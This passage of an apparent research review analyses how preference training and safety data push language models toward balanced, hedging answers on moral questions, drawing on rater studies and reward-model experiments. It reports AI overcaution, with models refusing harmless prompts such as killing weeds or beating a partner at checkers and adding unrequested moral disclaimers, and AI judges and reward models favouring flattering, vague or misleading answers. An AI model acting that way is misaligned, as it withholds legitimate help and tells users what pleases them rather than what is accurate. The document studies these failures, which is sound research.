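A 67% win rate would not by itself make a model give balanced answers nearly all the time, but preference optimisation can enlarge the difference enormously. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard solution for a model that maximises reward minus a penalty for drift:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

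Here π_ref is the model before this step, usually the SFT model, and β again sets the drift penalty. A reward lead of 0.727 (the unrounded value of 0.73) multiplies the odds of a balanced answer by exp(0.727/β), which is about 1,400 at β = 0.1. A model that gave a balanced answer 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9) would then give one more than 99% of the time (odds of about 160 to 1).

Such a low β is common. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that if a model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, and 80% of raters prefer one of them, the model will give that answer 99.9999% of the time after training with β = 0.1.

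Slocum and his co-authors trace this uniformity to the drift penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point and also rewards it for spreading probability over different answers. Because β sets the strength of both effects, a developer who lowers it to let the model learn more from the raters also removes most of the reward for variety. They propose a separate weight for each effect. In the abortion example, with a variety weight of 1, a model that was initially undecided between the balanced answer and "yes" would choose the balanced answer 67% of the time, just as the raters do. With the usual penalty at β = 0.1, it would do so 99.9% of the time.

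Slocum and colleagues worry mainly that models will repeat the majority's opinion and drop everyone else's. A model can become just as uniform by repeating a balanced answer, when one is available and raters find it acceptable. Each reply then mentions several opinions, but the replies hardly differ from one another. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without a drift penalty, the best policy would be to give the single highest-scoring answer every time.

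However, optimisation can only make an existing habit more common. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) notes that an answer with zero probability before optimisation still has zero probability afterwards. With the 1,400-fold increase, a balanced answer that starts at 1% rises to about 94%, but one that starts at 1 in 100,000 reaches only 1.4%. Something earlier, such as SFT examples or the base model's training text, must therefore have made balanced answers reasonably common.

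The figure of 1,400 also applies to an ideal end point that real training may not reach. In addition, β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. Lamparth and colleagues note that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A developer can make the increase much larger or smaller by rescaling the rewards, without changing β.

### Questions on which raters agree

Nearly all raters agree that cruelty for fun is wrong. Even if they like a balanced answer almost as much as a committed one, at 1.5 against 2, the committed answer wins 62% of the time and scores 0.5 higher. Training at β = 0.1 then cuts the odds of a balanced answer about 150-fold, so a model that gave one 10% of the time would do so less than 0.1% of the time. Real raters would probably like a balanced answer about cruelty much less, which would make it even rarer.

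If the reward model could score every question separately, pooled ratings would produce balanced answers on abortion and remove them on cruelty, because the model's hedging would follow human disagreement. Pooling can explain hedging on settled questions only if the reward model also learns that balanced answers are good in general and applies this too widely.

That step is possible because a reward model uses the same internal parameters for every question. On moral questions, a very crude reward model might only be able to distinguish balanced answers from committed ones, so it would give all balanced answers the same bonus. Suppose 80% of the moral questions in its training data are like the abortion question, where balanced answers win 67% of the time, and 20% are like the cruelty question, where they win 38%. Balanced answers then win about 61% of the time overall, so the best-fitting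 bonus is about 0.47. The bonus also applies to cruelty, where every rater leans towards committed answers. At β = 0.1, it would raise the share of balanced answers about cruelty from 10% to 92%. With these win rates, the bonus is positive whenever contested questions make up more than about 41% of the set.

Real reward models can distinguish far more than this. But Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and others showing that, when a reward model adds up weighted features of an answer, the best-fitting model can rank one answer higher even though every rater prefers the other. This happens because the weights that suit most comparisons are wrong for that pair. Later work extended the result to more flexible models. These proofs show that the error can happen but don't establish how often it does.

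Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found a similar error in practice. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature, such as length or vagueness, became stronger while the rest stayed roughly the same, then compared four reward models' preferences with people's. They defined vagueness as making many non-specific claims instead of a few specific ones. For this feature, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's more than half the time, and the models scored the vague version higher much more often than people preferred it. Across the five features studied, the strength of a feature had a slight negative correlation with human preference (−0.12 on average) but a positive one with reward-model preference (+0.36).

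The template is often vague in this sense and often takes the form of a list. In a sample of the reward models' training data, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers used one. The reward models mostly agreed with people about lists, so they had not exaggerated that preference much. The vagueness test used questions about language-technology research, so its relevance to moral questions is an inference. The error was at least partly correctable, since the reward models' disagreement with people over vagueness fell by almost 23 percentage points after Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the vaguer answer lost.

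Reward models can also favour confident wording. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty on long answers, it began to express more confidence and became less accurate on open trivia questions. Without the penalty, its expressed confidence did not change. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a correction for a reward model's handling of uncertainty, which reversed which answer scored higher in 257 pairs. On a scale from 1 to 10, expressed uncertainty averaged 2.40 in the answers that scored higher before the correction and 3.29 in those that scored higher after it. These results weaken the case that reward models favour all forms of hedging. They are less relevant to the "many perspectives" template, because a sentence such as "There are strong arguments on both sides" can be worded with complete assurance.

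A reward model would need some sign of which questions are contested to limit balanced answers to those questions. In the two-group example, "yes" and "no" get equal scores, whereas on a settled question their scores would be far apart. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that pooled training leaves a reward model unable to distinguish unanimous raters from evenly split ones, which is too strong as a general claim. Equal scores are still ambiguous, though, because they could also mean that nobody cares which answer they get.

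Trained reward models seem to lose much of this information. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers, and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. The reward models they tested favoured one answer about as decisively on these pairs as on pairs where people agreed, even when trained on every rater's label instead of the majority's choice. But more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request, so most were not moral divisions like the one in the abortion example.

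### Changing the assumptions

The result for abortion depends heavily on the invented utility of 1.5 for the balanced answer. Raters who consider such an answer evasive would give it a lower utility. The next table changes that utility but keeps the two equal groups, their other utilities, the 10% starting habit and β = 0.1.

| Utility of the balanced answer | Pooled win rate against either committed answer | Share of balanced answers after training |
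|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 99% |
| 1 | 61% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% |
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| −0.5 | 45% | 1% |
| −1 | 39% | 0.1% |

Training makes balanced answers more common if raters score them above 0, the halfway point between their own side's answer (2) and the other side's (−2), and removes them if raters score them below it. A balanced answer can therefore succeed even if raters find it clearly worse than their own side's answer, as long as they find the other side's answer worse than the balanced one by a larger margin. On a question where people disagree mildly, the other side's answer might get 1.8 instead of −2, and a balanced answer at 1.5 would then lose to both committed answers. So pooling favours balance when people strongly dislike the other side's answer, not whenever they disagree. Rating studies would have to measure whether real raters score balanced answers above the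 halfway point.

Raters may also have no settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that ratings range from stable preferences to responses that reflect no preference. Random labels weaken the effect but do not reverse it. If half of the labels in the original example were random, the balanced answer's win rate would drop from 67% to 59%, and optimisation would still raise the share of balanced answers from 10% to about 79%.

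The example assumes that raters express their own taste, but many work from instructions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes an "extension" model in which raters try to apply the designers' preferences. Suppose the designers ask for no side-taking, as OpenAI did in 2022, and all raters therefore score the balanced answer 2 and both committed answers −2. The balanced answer would then win 98% of its comparisons, however the raters were divided on abortion. If they applied the instruction to every moral question, the balanced answer would also win on cruelty. The hedging on this settled question would come from the instruction, not from pooling or an error by the reward model. An instruction to prefer direct answers could have the opposite effect, even on abortion.

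Under the extension model, designers should also remove raters whose preferences diverge too far from their own. If the designers favour one side, this could turn a divided pool into one with a majority above 84%, and the balanced answer would lose.

Finally, the comparisons may not include a balanced answer. If raters see only "yes" and "no" and are evenly split, the two answers get equal scores and training does not change how often the model gives each. If 55% of raters favour yes, a model that started out undecided between the two would answer yes about 87% of the time at β = 0.1, so pooling would make it more committed to one answer. The score of a balanced answer would then depend entirely on what the reward model had learned from other questions. Comparing two balanced answers would not help either, since it shows which list of views raters prefer, not whether they wanted a list. Bhatia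 and colleagues found that common preference datasets changed models' stances little, as one would expect if the answers in each pair seldom differ in stance.

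## What people and reward models prefer

In the invented example with two groups of raters, training favoured balanced answers only if raters rated them above the midpoint between their own side's answer and the other side's. A 2026 survey by Jonathan Stray and colleagues allows a rough check with real people. Their paper, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, defines a neutral answer as one that gets high and equal approval from people who disagree. Their dataset, PARETO, records how 7,434 Americans judged chat models' answers.

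### Approval of two-sided answers

Stray and colleagues chose 20 policy issues that divide Americans mainly over values, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit, some neutral and some angry. They collected eight answers to each question, or 1,600 in all. Five were the default answers of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, one for each side and one balanced.

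The balanced answer was a careful version of the template. In 150 words, GPT-5.4 had to open by acknowledging several perspectives, give each side a paragraph of equal length, and close with the trade-offs, without taking a side.

Participants stated their own position on four issues and read one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair", for a total of 208,152 ratings. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

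| Answer | Participants on the conservative side of the issue | Participants on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One-sided, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Models' default answers | 0.59 to 0.64 | 0.61 to 0.72 |

Participants liked their own side's answer best, but their approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% lower on average. The two sides' approval of the balanced answer differed by less than 5% on average. It scored at most 2% lower on fairness than the answer from a participant's own side.

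The halfway point between approval of the two one-sided answers is about 0.61 for conservatives and 0.62 for liberals. Both groups place the balanced answer higher, more than three-quarters of the way up from the other side's answer to their own. On the scale of the earlier example, that corresponds to a utility slightly above 1, at which training raised the share of balanced answers from 10% to over 90%. The comparison is loose because nobody knows how a difference in approval translates into choices between two answers. If differences in approval affect those choices only weakly, the balanced answer still wins the pooled comparison, but by a smaller margin.

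The main exception was abortion, where conservatives approved of the balanced answer 26% less than of their own side's answer. If they approved of their own side's answer at near the average of 0.74, the balanced answer scored about 0.55 with them, below the average halfway point. It would then win a pooled comparison only if supporters of legal abortion liked it enough. Liberals approved of the balanced answer on moving police funding to social services 14% less than of their own side's. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to participants who objected to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" about school vouchers.

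Participants strongly disliked 4% of balanced answers, 7% of default answers and 14% of one-sided ones, giving them average ratings of 0.25 or lower. The researchers also asked for written comments and had a language model sort them by complaint. The next table covers only the strongly disliked answers, and one comment could contain several complaints.

| Complaint | Balanced answers | Default answers |
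|---|---|---|
| One-sided or unbalanced | 45% | 49% |
| Oversimplified | 45% | 43% |
| Unclear or incoherent | 20% | 10% |
| Generic or canned | 18% | 15% |
| Did not answer the question | 18% | 15% |
| False balance | 10% | 6% |

Nearly half of these comments on balanced answers complained of one-sidedness, even though the answers gave each side a paragraph of the same length. The list has no category for evasion, and the nearest categories (canned answers, unanswered questions and false balance) each applied to less than 1% of all balanced answers. Some participants did value commitment, however. Among the answers that people liked, comments praised a reasoned stance in 26% of the one-sided answers and 9% of the balanced ones.

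Participants rated answers one at a time instead of comparing them, as is done for the data developers use in training. They judged replies to other people's questions, and the balanced replies were short and full of arguments. The one-sided answers were unusually blunt because the researchers had told GPT-5.4 to state each side's arguments as facts. The study didn't include committed answers that acknowledged the other side and admitted some doubt, which might have done better with people who disagreed. The researchers also chose divisive issues, so the study doesn't show how people would rate a balanced answer about cruelty for fun.

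### Perceived political slant

A year earlier, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans which way AI models' answers leaned politically. They collected 180,126 assessments from 10,007 people, who compared pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Stanford's Graduate School of Business reports that respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed on the direction.

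When the researchers then instructed models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and respondents saw less slant in them. Republicans also reported modestly more interest in using the models. A company that wants customers from both parties therefore has some reason to make its model less decisive on politics, whatever its raters prefer.

Perceived slant is a poor measure of whether people like an answer, though. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal may have no slant and still get little approval.

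### What training comparisons reward

In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues audited seven widely used sets of training comparisons. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. For each remaining pair of answers, they converted both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They then used a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder to describe each difference with about four of 32 features.

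A language model gave each feature a plain description, such as "uses emojis". The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length. The table shows the features most relevant to hedging.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Gives substantive information about abortion | +11 |
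| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone and avoids partisan language | +9 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
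| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |

PRISM is the most useful of these datasets because its creators encouraged raters to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. Those raters marked down answers that asserted an opinion and, even more, answers that declined to give one. Both results make sense if raters wanted to hear the arguments. They gave higher ratings to substantive information and neutral language, and lower ratings to answers that said little on the grounds that the model had no opinions. They would probably have marked down "I don't have any opinions on that", a reply OpenAI accepts, unless some arguments followed.

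The template often combines a disclaimer, which lowers a response's score, with a list of views, which raises it. Training on PRISM should therefore favour the list and discourage the disclaimer.

The effects are smaller than in the invented example. A 9-point change means that a neutral-sounding answer beats a less neutral one about 54.5% of the time, a lead of about 0.18 in the reward model's score. Under the ideal formula with β = 0.1, this lead multiplies the odds of a neutral answer by about six. A model that gave neutral answers 10% of the time would then give them about 40% of the time, not 99%. By the same calculation, a 14-point penalty cuts the odds of declining to give an opinion about 17-fold.

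Movva and colleagues warn that their features may not have caused the raters' choices. Raters might have chosen answers with a neutral tone because those answers were better informed. A reward model can learn to associate a neutral tone with preferred answers either way.

The Reddit figure suggests that preferences depend on the setting, since people asking strangers for advice there preferred definitive answers. Developers often mix several datasets, so they may be training on conflicting preferences.

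A dataset may also not show whether raters prefer neutral answers. Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction as PRISM, to hold conversations about values, but all four candidate answers came from one model prompted for diverse values. The answers differed in matters such as optimism and concern for the environment, not in whether they engaged with the question. PRISM used answers from 21 models, some of which declined to discuss a topic while others gave details.

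One pair of answers in the individual ratings collected by Zhang and colleagues would teach a model little about whether to take a position, whichever answer won. Someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Raters disagreed about the length, but neither quoted passage recommends a metal.

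Standard reward models score pairs of responses that divide raters as decisively as other pairs. But Zhang and colleagues trained a different kind of reward model, which predicts how much raters will vary as well as their average judgement. They measured how well it separated strongly divided pairs from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.62 on one dataset, against 0.46 for a standard model trained on majority choices. This result is weak, but it suggests that a developer could train a reward model to recognise some contested questions and treat them differently.

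### Refusals

The penalty on refusals was the largest effect that Movva and colleagues found in LMArena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers. A reward model they trained on these votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of test cases, below the 25% expected from guessing. After they reversed the votes in up to 1,000 of the examples that showed the penalty most strongly, the figure rose to 46.2%.

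Other evidence on users supports this. A 2025 study by Pasch, cited in Kireyev's *RAW* (2026), examined about 50,000 votes on the same website and found that refusing on ethical grounds cut an answer's win rate from 36% to 8%. Kireyev himself studied whether users kept talking. Because a chat model's output is partly random, the same model sometimes refuses one request and grants a nearly identical one. He compared what users did next in each case, using two large collections of real conversations and concentrating on requests that a moderation tool had flagged as at least slightly risky.

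Kireyev had enough data for precise estimates in 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4. The other six showed no clear effect. For GPT-3.5 the estimate was positive, though very imprecise. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users who retried the refused request, so another message is an imperfect sign of satisfaction. He suggests using the same method to measure the effect of hedging, which would test balanced answers on the people who asked the questions.

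Most of these refusals concerned risky requests, not moral questions such as whether euthanasia is wrong. Users who resent being refused a sexual story might react differently to a model that declines to discuss abortion. PRISM offers evidence closer to the moral case, since its participants also gave lower scores to responses that withheld an opinion.

HH-RLHF is the exception because its raters preferred a refusal when the request was violent or illegal. Anthropic built the dataset partly to make its assistant harmless, while LMArena's visitors came to try out models. A developer can therefore get ratings that favour refusal by choosing suitable prompts and instructions.

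In tests by Zhang and colleagues, AI judges usually preferred answers that complied to answers that refused, although their own training to refuse might be expected to make them favour refusals more than people do. The first test used prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data and pairs of answers on which human raters disagreed. The complying answer won 68% of the time and lost 18%, and the rest were ties. The researchers also examined the 50 prompts most likely to divide people in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. On 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always scored the complying answer higher.

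When both answers were refusals, the judge did strongly prefer some kinds to others. A refusal that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time against one that did not, and a refusal that criticised the user's request or values won 65%. A plain statement that the model could not comply won only 22%. User studies reviewed in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that people also generally prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives. AI feedback might therefore teach a model to replace a curt refusal with a longer reply containing advice or a lecture.

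These results do not settle whether AI judges tolerate refusals more than typical users do, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked pairs that people disagreed on.

### Vague answers

Reward models and AI judges may also favour the balanced answer for its style. Bharadwaj and colleagues found reward models that overrated vague answers, and a similar bias in three AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judges differed most from people on vagueness and length.

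Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less than specific ones because vague statements are harder to prove false. In their example about regular exercise, the specific answer is that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague answer is that it helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. Similarly, "some people stress bodily autonomy" is harder to fault than "abortion should be legal".

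A vague answer is clearly worse on the research questions in this test, but a reader asking a value question may want a reply that briefly covers many considerations. The bias would therefore matter most when a reader wants a specific argument and the model gives a list of views with no substance.

Zhang and colleagues found a related preference in an AI judge. When requests were ambiguous, the judge scored answers that covered several interpretations 8.48 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.94 for answers that asked the user to clarify. Such a judge might also score a list of moral views above a question about what the user means, although the test did not cover moral disagreements.

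AI judges also favor answers that agree with the user, which works against balance. When a user's question contained an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, the judges chose the more flattering and agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. AI feedback could therefore teach a model to give a balanced answer to "Should abortion be legal?" but to agree with a user who has already taken a side.

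### Confidence about facts, balance about values

Even if raters reward hedging on moral questions, they punish it on factual ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports this penalty for an early open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The researchers gave the model questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening words of an answer. Plain openings such as "The answer is" scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and uncertain ones such as "I think it's" scored −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater would choose the plain opening over the uncertain one more than 99% of the time.

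Human raters were much less extreme than the reward model. In the datasets used to train it, expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. When one text in a pair expressed uncertainty and the other was plain, raters chose the uncertain one 9% less often. The reward model may have exaggerated the raters' mild dislike of uncertainty, as later reward models did with vagueness. However, it was tested on fragments that contained no answer.

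The models changed in the same direction. Base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more uncertain expressions than emphatic ones, and the versions trained on human preferences did the opposite.

These models date from 2023 or earlier, but the penalty in HH-RLHF that Movva and colleagues found in 2026 supports the older result. The two findings are not fully independent, because the OpenAssistant reward model was trained partly on HH-RLHF.

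Despite the penalty, expressions of uncertainty can help people decide which answers to trust. In an experiment for *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants played a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin and decided whether to trust its answers. When Marvin's wording matched its accuracy, players learned within about 20 rounds to trust nearly all its emphatic answers and almost none of its uncertain ones. They were right 97% of the time overall. Ratings that discourage such wording therefore remove useful information.

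The same preferences can produce both results. Everyone who asks for the capital of Palau wants the same thing, so a plain answer pleases all the raters and none of them would prefer a hedge. On abortion, PARETO's participants also liked a confident answer best if it came from their own side. Because they were on different sides, pooling their ratings favors a balanced answer, as the Borda argument predicts.

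An answer like "I think it's Ngerulmud" is penalized for expressing uncertainty, but a balanced answer can withhold a verdict without using words like "I think" or "perhaps".

Answers that take a side but admit doubt may therefore get the lowest ratings. "I lean towards yes, but I could be wrong" annoys people who favour no, and also loses points for expressing uncertainty. On a hard moral question, that reply would tell the user the most about how unsure the model is. This prediction combines two separate findings, and none of these studies tested it directly.

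The preference for balanced answers may apply only to moral questions on which people disagree, or it may extend to any question that sounds moral. The best test would be to collect ratings of answers to moral questions on which people agree, such as whether cruelty for fun is wrong.

### Ratings without a settled preference

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper, argues that some ratings reflect no preference at all. It draws on decades of survey research, which found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. The paper tests its claim on PRISM, where some raters scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In about 20% of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

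In another example, a user asked whether Kanye is a good role model, and one rater gave the model's noncommittal reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers suggest that the rater may have seen it as fair the first time and evasive the second. They call this a constructed preference, one that a person forms on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. They usually classified inconsistent ratings of value-laden content this way.

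They classified these cases by their own judgement, and only 44 involved an identical exchange that received clearly different scores. Still, the example suggests that the same balanced answer can seem fair or evasive depending on what came before it. A rater who has just read several empty replies might mark it down, while one who has just read a rant might welcome it.

This instability also affects the PRISM results above, because the 9-point bonus for neutral language comes from the same dataset. Random inconsistency would only weaken the effect, but if the ratings depend on the order or wording of the answers, the reward model may learn to score order or wording instead. Random inconsistency affects PARETO less, because it averages over thousands of people and finds the same pattern for approval, fairness and trust.

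On divisive issues, ratings give developers an incentive to train models to give balanced answers, particularly ones that contain real arguments. Ordinary users' ratings don't give developers an incentive to train models to refuse. If a model declines to discuss moral questions, the refusal is more likely to come from developers' instructions to raters or from examples that taught the model to refuse.

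## Training experiments on refusal and safety data

Developers teach a model to decline harmful requests by showing it examples, such as a question about breaking into a house followed by a polite refusal. The examples don't mark which part of the question made it harmful, so the model can learn to recognise either the harm itself or the words, topics and tone that harmful requests often share.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 256 refused requests and 1,024 answered ones, and the word "torture" appears in 13 of the refused requests and one of the answered ones. A model that relied on this word alone would refuse 93% of the requests containing it (13 in 14), so it would probably refuse to say whether torturing a cat for fun is wrong. If the developer added ten answered questions about torture, its refusal rate for such requests would fall to 54% (13 in 24).

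So far this explains only a refusal. Developers also penalise flat refusals, which users dislike. This could turn the refusal into a balanced answer, but the penalty isn't enough by itself. Suppose that after SFT the model refuses the question about the cat 60% of the time and gives a balanced answer and a committed answer 20% of the time each. If preference optimisation removes the refusals and rewards the other two kinds equally, the model will give each of them half the time. To get mostly balanced answers, the training must also reward them more than committed ones. The difference can be small. By the formula for the ideal end point, an extra 0.2 points of reward at β = 0.1 would raise balanced answers to 88%. A cautious rater or a harmlessness principle could create that difference.

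Refusals and balanced answers can also be hard to tell apart. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks why Latinos are privileged, and one reply is that Latinos, like all people, can experience both privilege and oppression. The researchers classify this reply as a refusal. Differences between two refusals contributed to 20% of the disagreements they examined in one dataset, so a model could be trained toward any of several kinds of refusal.

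### Anthropic's assistant of April 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) is an early report of refusals spreading to harmless subjects. The researchers, at Anthropic, trained an assistant on two sets of comparisons between replies. For the helpfulness set, crowdworkers asked for help or advice and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. For the harmlessness set, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of two, and the training treated the other as better. The first batch contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmful.

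Because crowdworkers kept choosing the worse reply, each conversation moved in a harmful direction. The data showed the model what to avoid but gave it little guidance on how to answer a harmful request thoughtfully. The model could easily learn to reply "I can't answer that", which was probably enough for a very good score. Earlier in the project, many models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and eight months later Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI to reduce evasiveness further.

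The researchers also trained reward models on different mixes of comparisons, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, with 42,000 comparisons each time. A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other kind, so after harmlessness training alone it tended to prefer the less helpful reply. The researchers do not report how often finished assistants avoided questions, but they write that shifting the balance between the two goals produced either models that were "extremely avoidant" on sensitive topics or models that were nearly always willing to discuss them.

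The final assistant's sample replies were uneven:

| Question | Reply | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the most beautiful person? | "I'm just an AI assistant with no opinion on subjective matters like beauty" | Refusal |
| Should two men be allowed to marry? | It has no personal opinion, but US law allows it and 60% of Americans support it, so "in short, yes" | Disclaimer, then an answer |
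| Are people with mental illness crazy? | Absolutely not | Committed answer |
| Can you tell me all about fracking? | An explanation, then the cases for and against this "very divisive issue" | Balanced answer |
| Shouldn't developed nations use their power to civilise the rest? | It totally disagrees, because no country is superior | Committed answer |

To avoid picking flattering samples, the researchers generated 17 replies to each prompt and printed the one their reward model ranked in the middle. But they chose the prompts, and five replies are too few to establish a pattern. Still, the assistant gave its firmest refusal to a question that could hardly harm anyone, while it came close to giving a verdict on same-sex marriage.

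Shared cues don't easily explain the reply about beauty, since the question doesn't resemble a request for help with a bank robbery. The disclaimer may instead have come from a set of exemplary dialogues. Before the preference training, the researchers had taught the model to behave as though it had just read them.

The ratings did not favor modest replies in general. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model wrongly preferred, with high confidence, a fluent but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance in three pairs of replies.

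### How much refusal data is too much

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) varied the amount of safety data in the training set. They took 20,000 general instructions with answers and added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples, which made up roughly 0.5% to 9% of the total. Each safety example paired a harmful question from Anthropic's crowdworkers with a safe answer written by GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. They used this data to train three small models, LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B.

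Adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training set, made the models substantially safer without much loss of ability. With too many, the models began to refuse safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones, such as a question about killing weeds. The general instructions came from the same sample however many safety examples were added, so the added examples are the likely cause. But GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals, so the models were also copying another model's answers, and this design can't separate that effect from the effect of training on refusals.

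Bianchi and colleagues tested the models with 40 instructions on controversial subjects. The instructions asked the models to argue for ugly claims, such as that people with disabilities are inferior. The scores measured how harmful the answers were, so a refusal and a balanced answer could both have passed as safe.

They tested for wrongful refusals with 50 prompts from an early version of *XSTest*. The full test (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 handwritten safe prompts of ten types, including questions about killing time at an airport, building a weapon in Minecraft and the meaning of "armed robbery". The researchers read every answer and counted full refusals separately from partial ones, in which a model both objected and answered.

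| Model tested in 2023 | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, cautious system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Röttger and colleagues attribute wrongful refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models are too sensitive to certain words. Removing the system prompt also cut Llama 2's full refusals by more than half, so a released model's wrongful refusals may depend as much on its system prompt as on its training data.

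Many of the refusals contained moral judgments. Llama 2 refused to help a user beat their partner at checkers on the grounds that such strategies were unethical. Mistral's model, with the cautious system prompt, objected on ethical grounds to blowing up a fake hospital in a film. If this pattern spread to questions about cruelty, the model would condemn cruelty. Refusal data could therefore make a model preachy instead of neutral, depending on what the refusals contain.

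### Which cues the models learn

*XSTest* used the prompts that models refused to infer what the models had learned. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested the mechanism more directly. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training request and keep the rest. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one legally and securely. GPT-4o then rewrote the harmless request in three stages, each less like the original. The last version of the filing cabinet request was only about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

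The researchers fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which at first refused very little. The training minimised

α × (error in refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (error in answering ordinary requests),

so a higher α gave the refusals more weight. The table shows how often the model refused the harmless requests.

| Harmless request | Before training | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
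| Original with the harm removed | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Least similar rewrite | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

Refusals became less common as the requests moved away from the training examples, as the cue explanation predicts. In another run, though, the ordinary requests were about 22,000 general instructions, and the trained model refused 96% of the school mathematics problems in a standard test, whereas it had refused none before. Mathematics problems contain no moral vocabulary, so this model must have learned something closer to refusing in general. When Xue and colleagues replaced the general instructions with 248 harmless requests built from the harmful ones, refusals of mathematics problems fell to 1%, but the model still refused 59% of the prompts in a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

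Commercial chat models do not refuse ordinary mathematics, so these doses are more extreme than any a developer would use in a released model. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes a milder case, in which safety-trained models refused more than 20% of prompts that only looked toxic. The tendency appeared early in fine-tuning. The paper's explanation is that a training step on one prompt also changes the model's response to prompts that it processes in a similar way.

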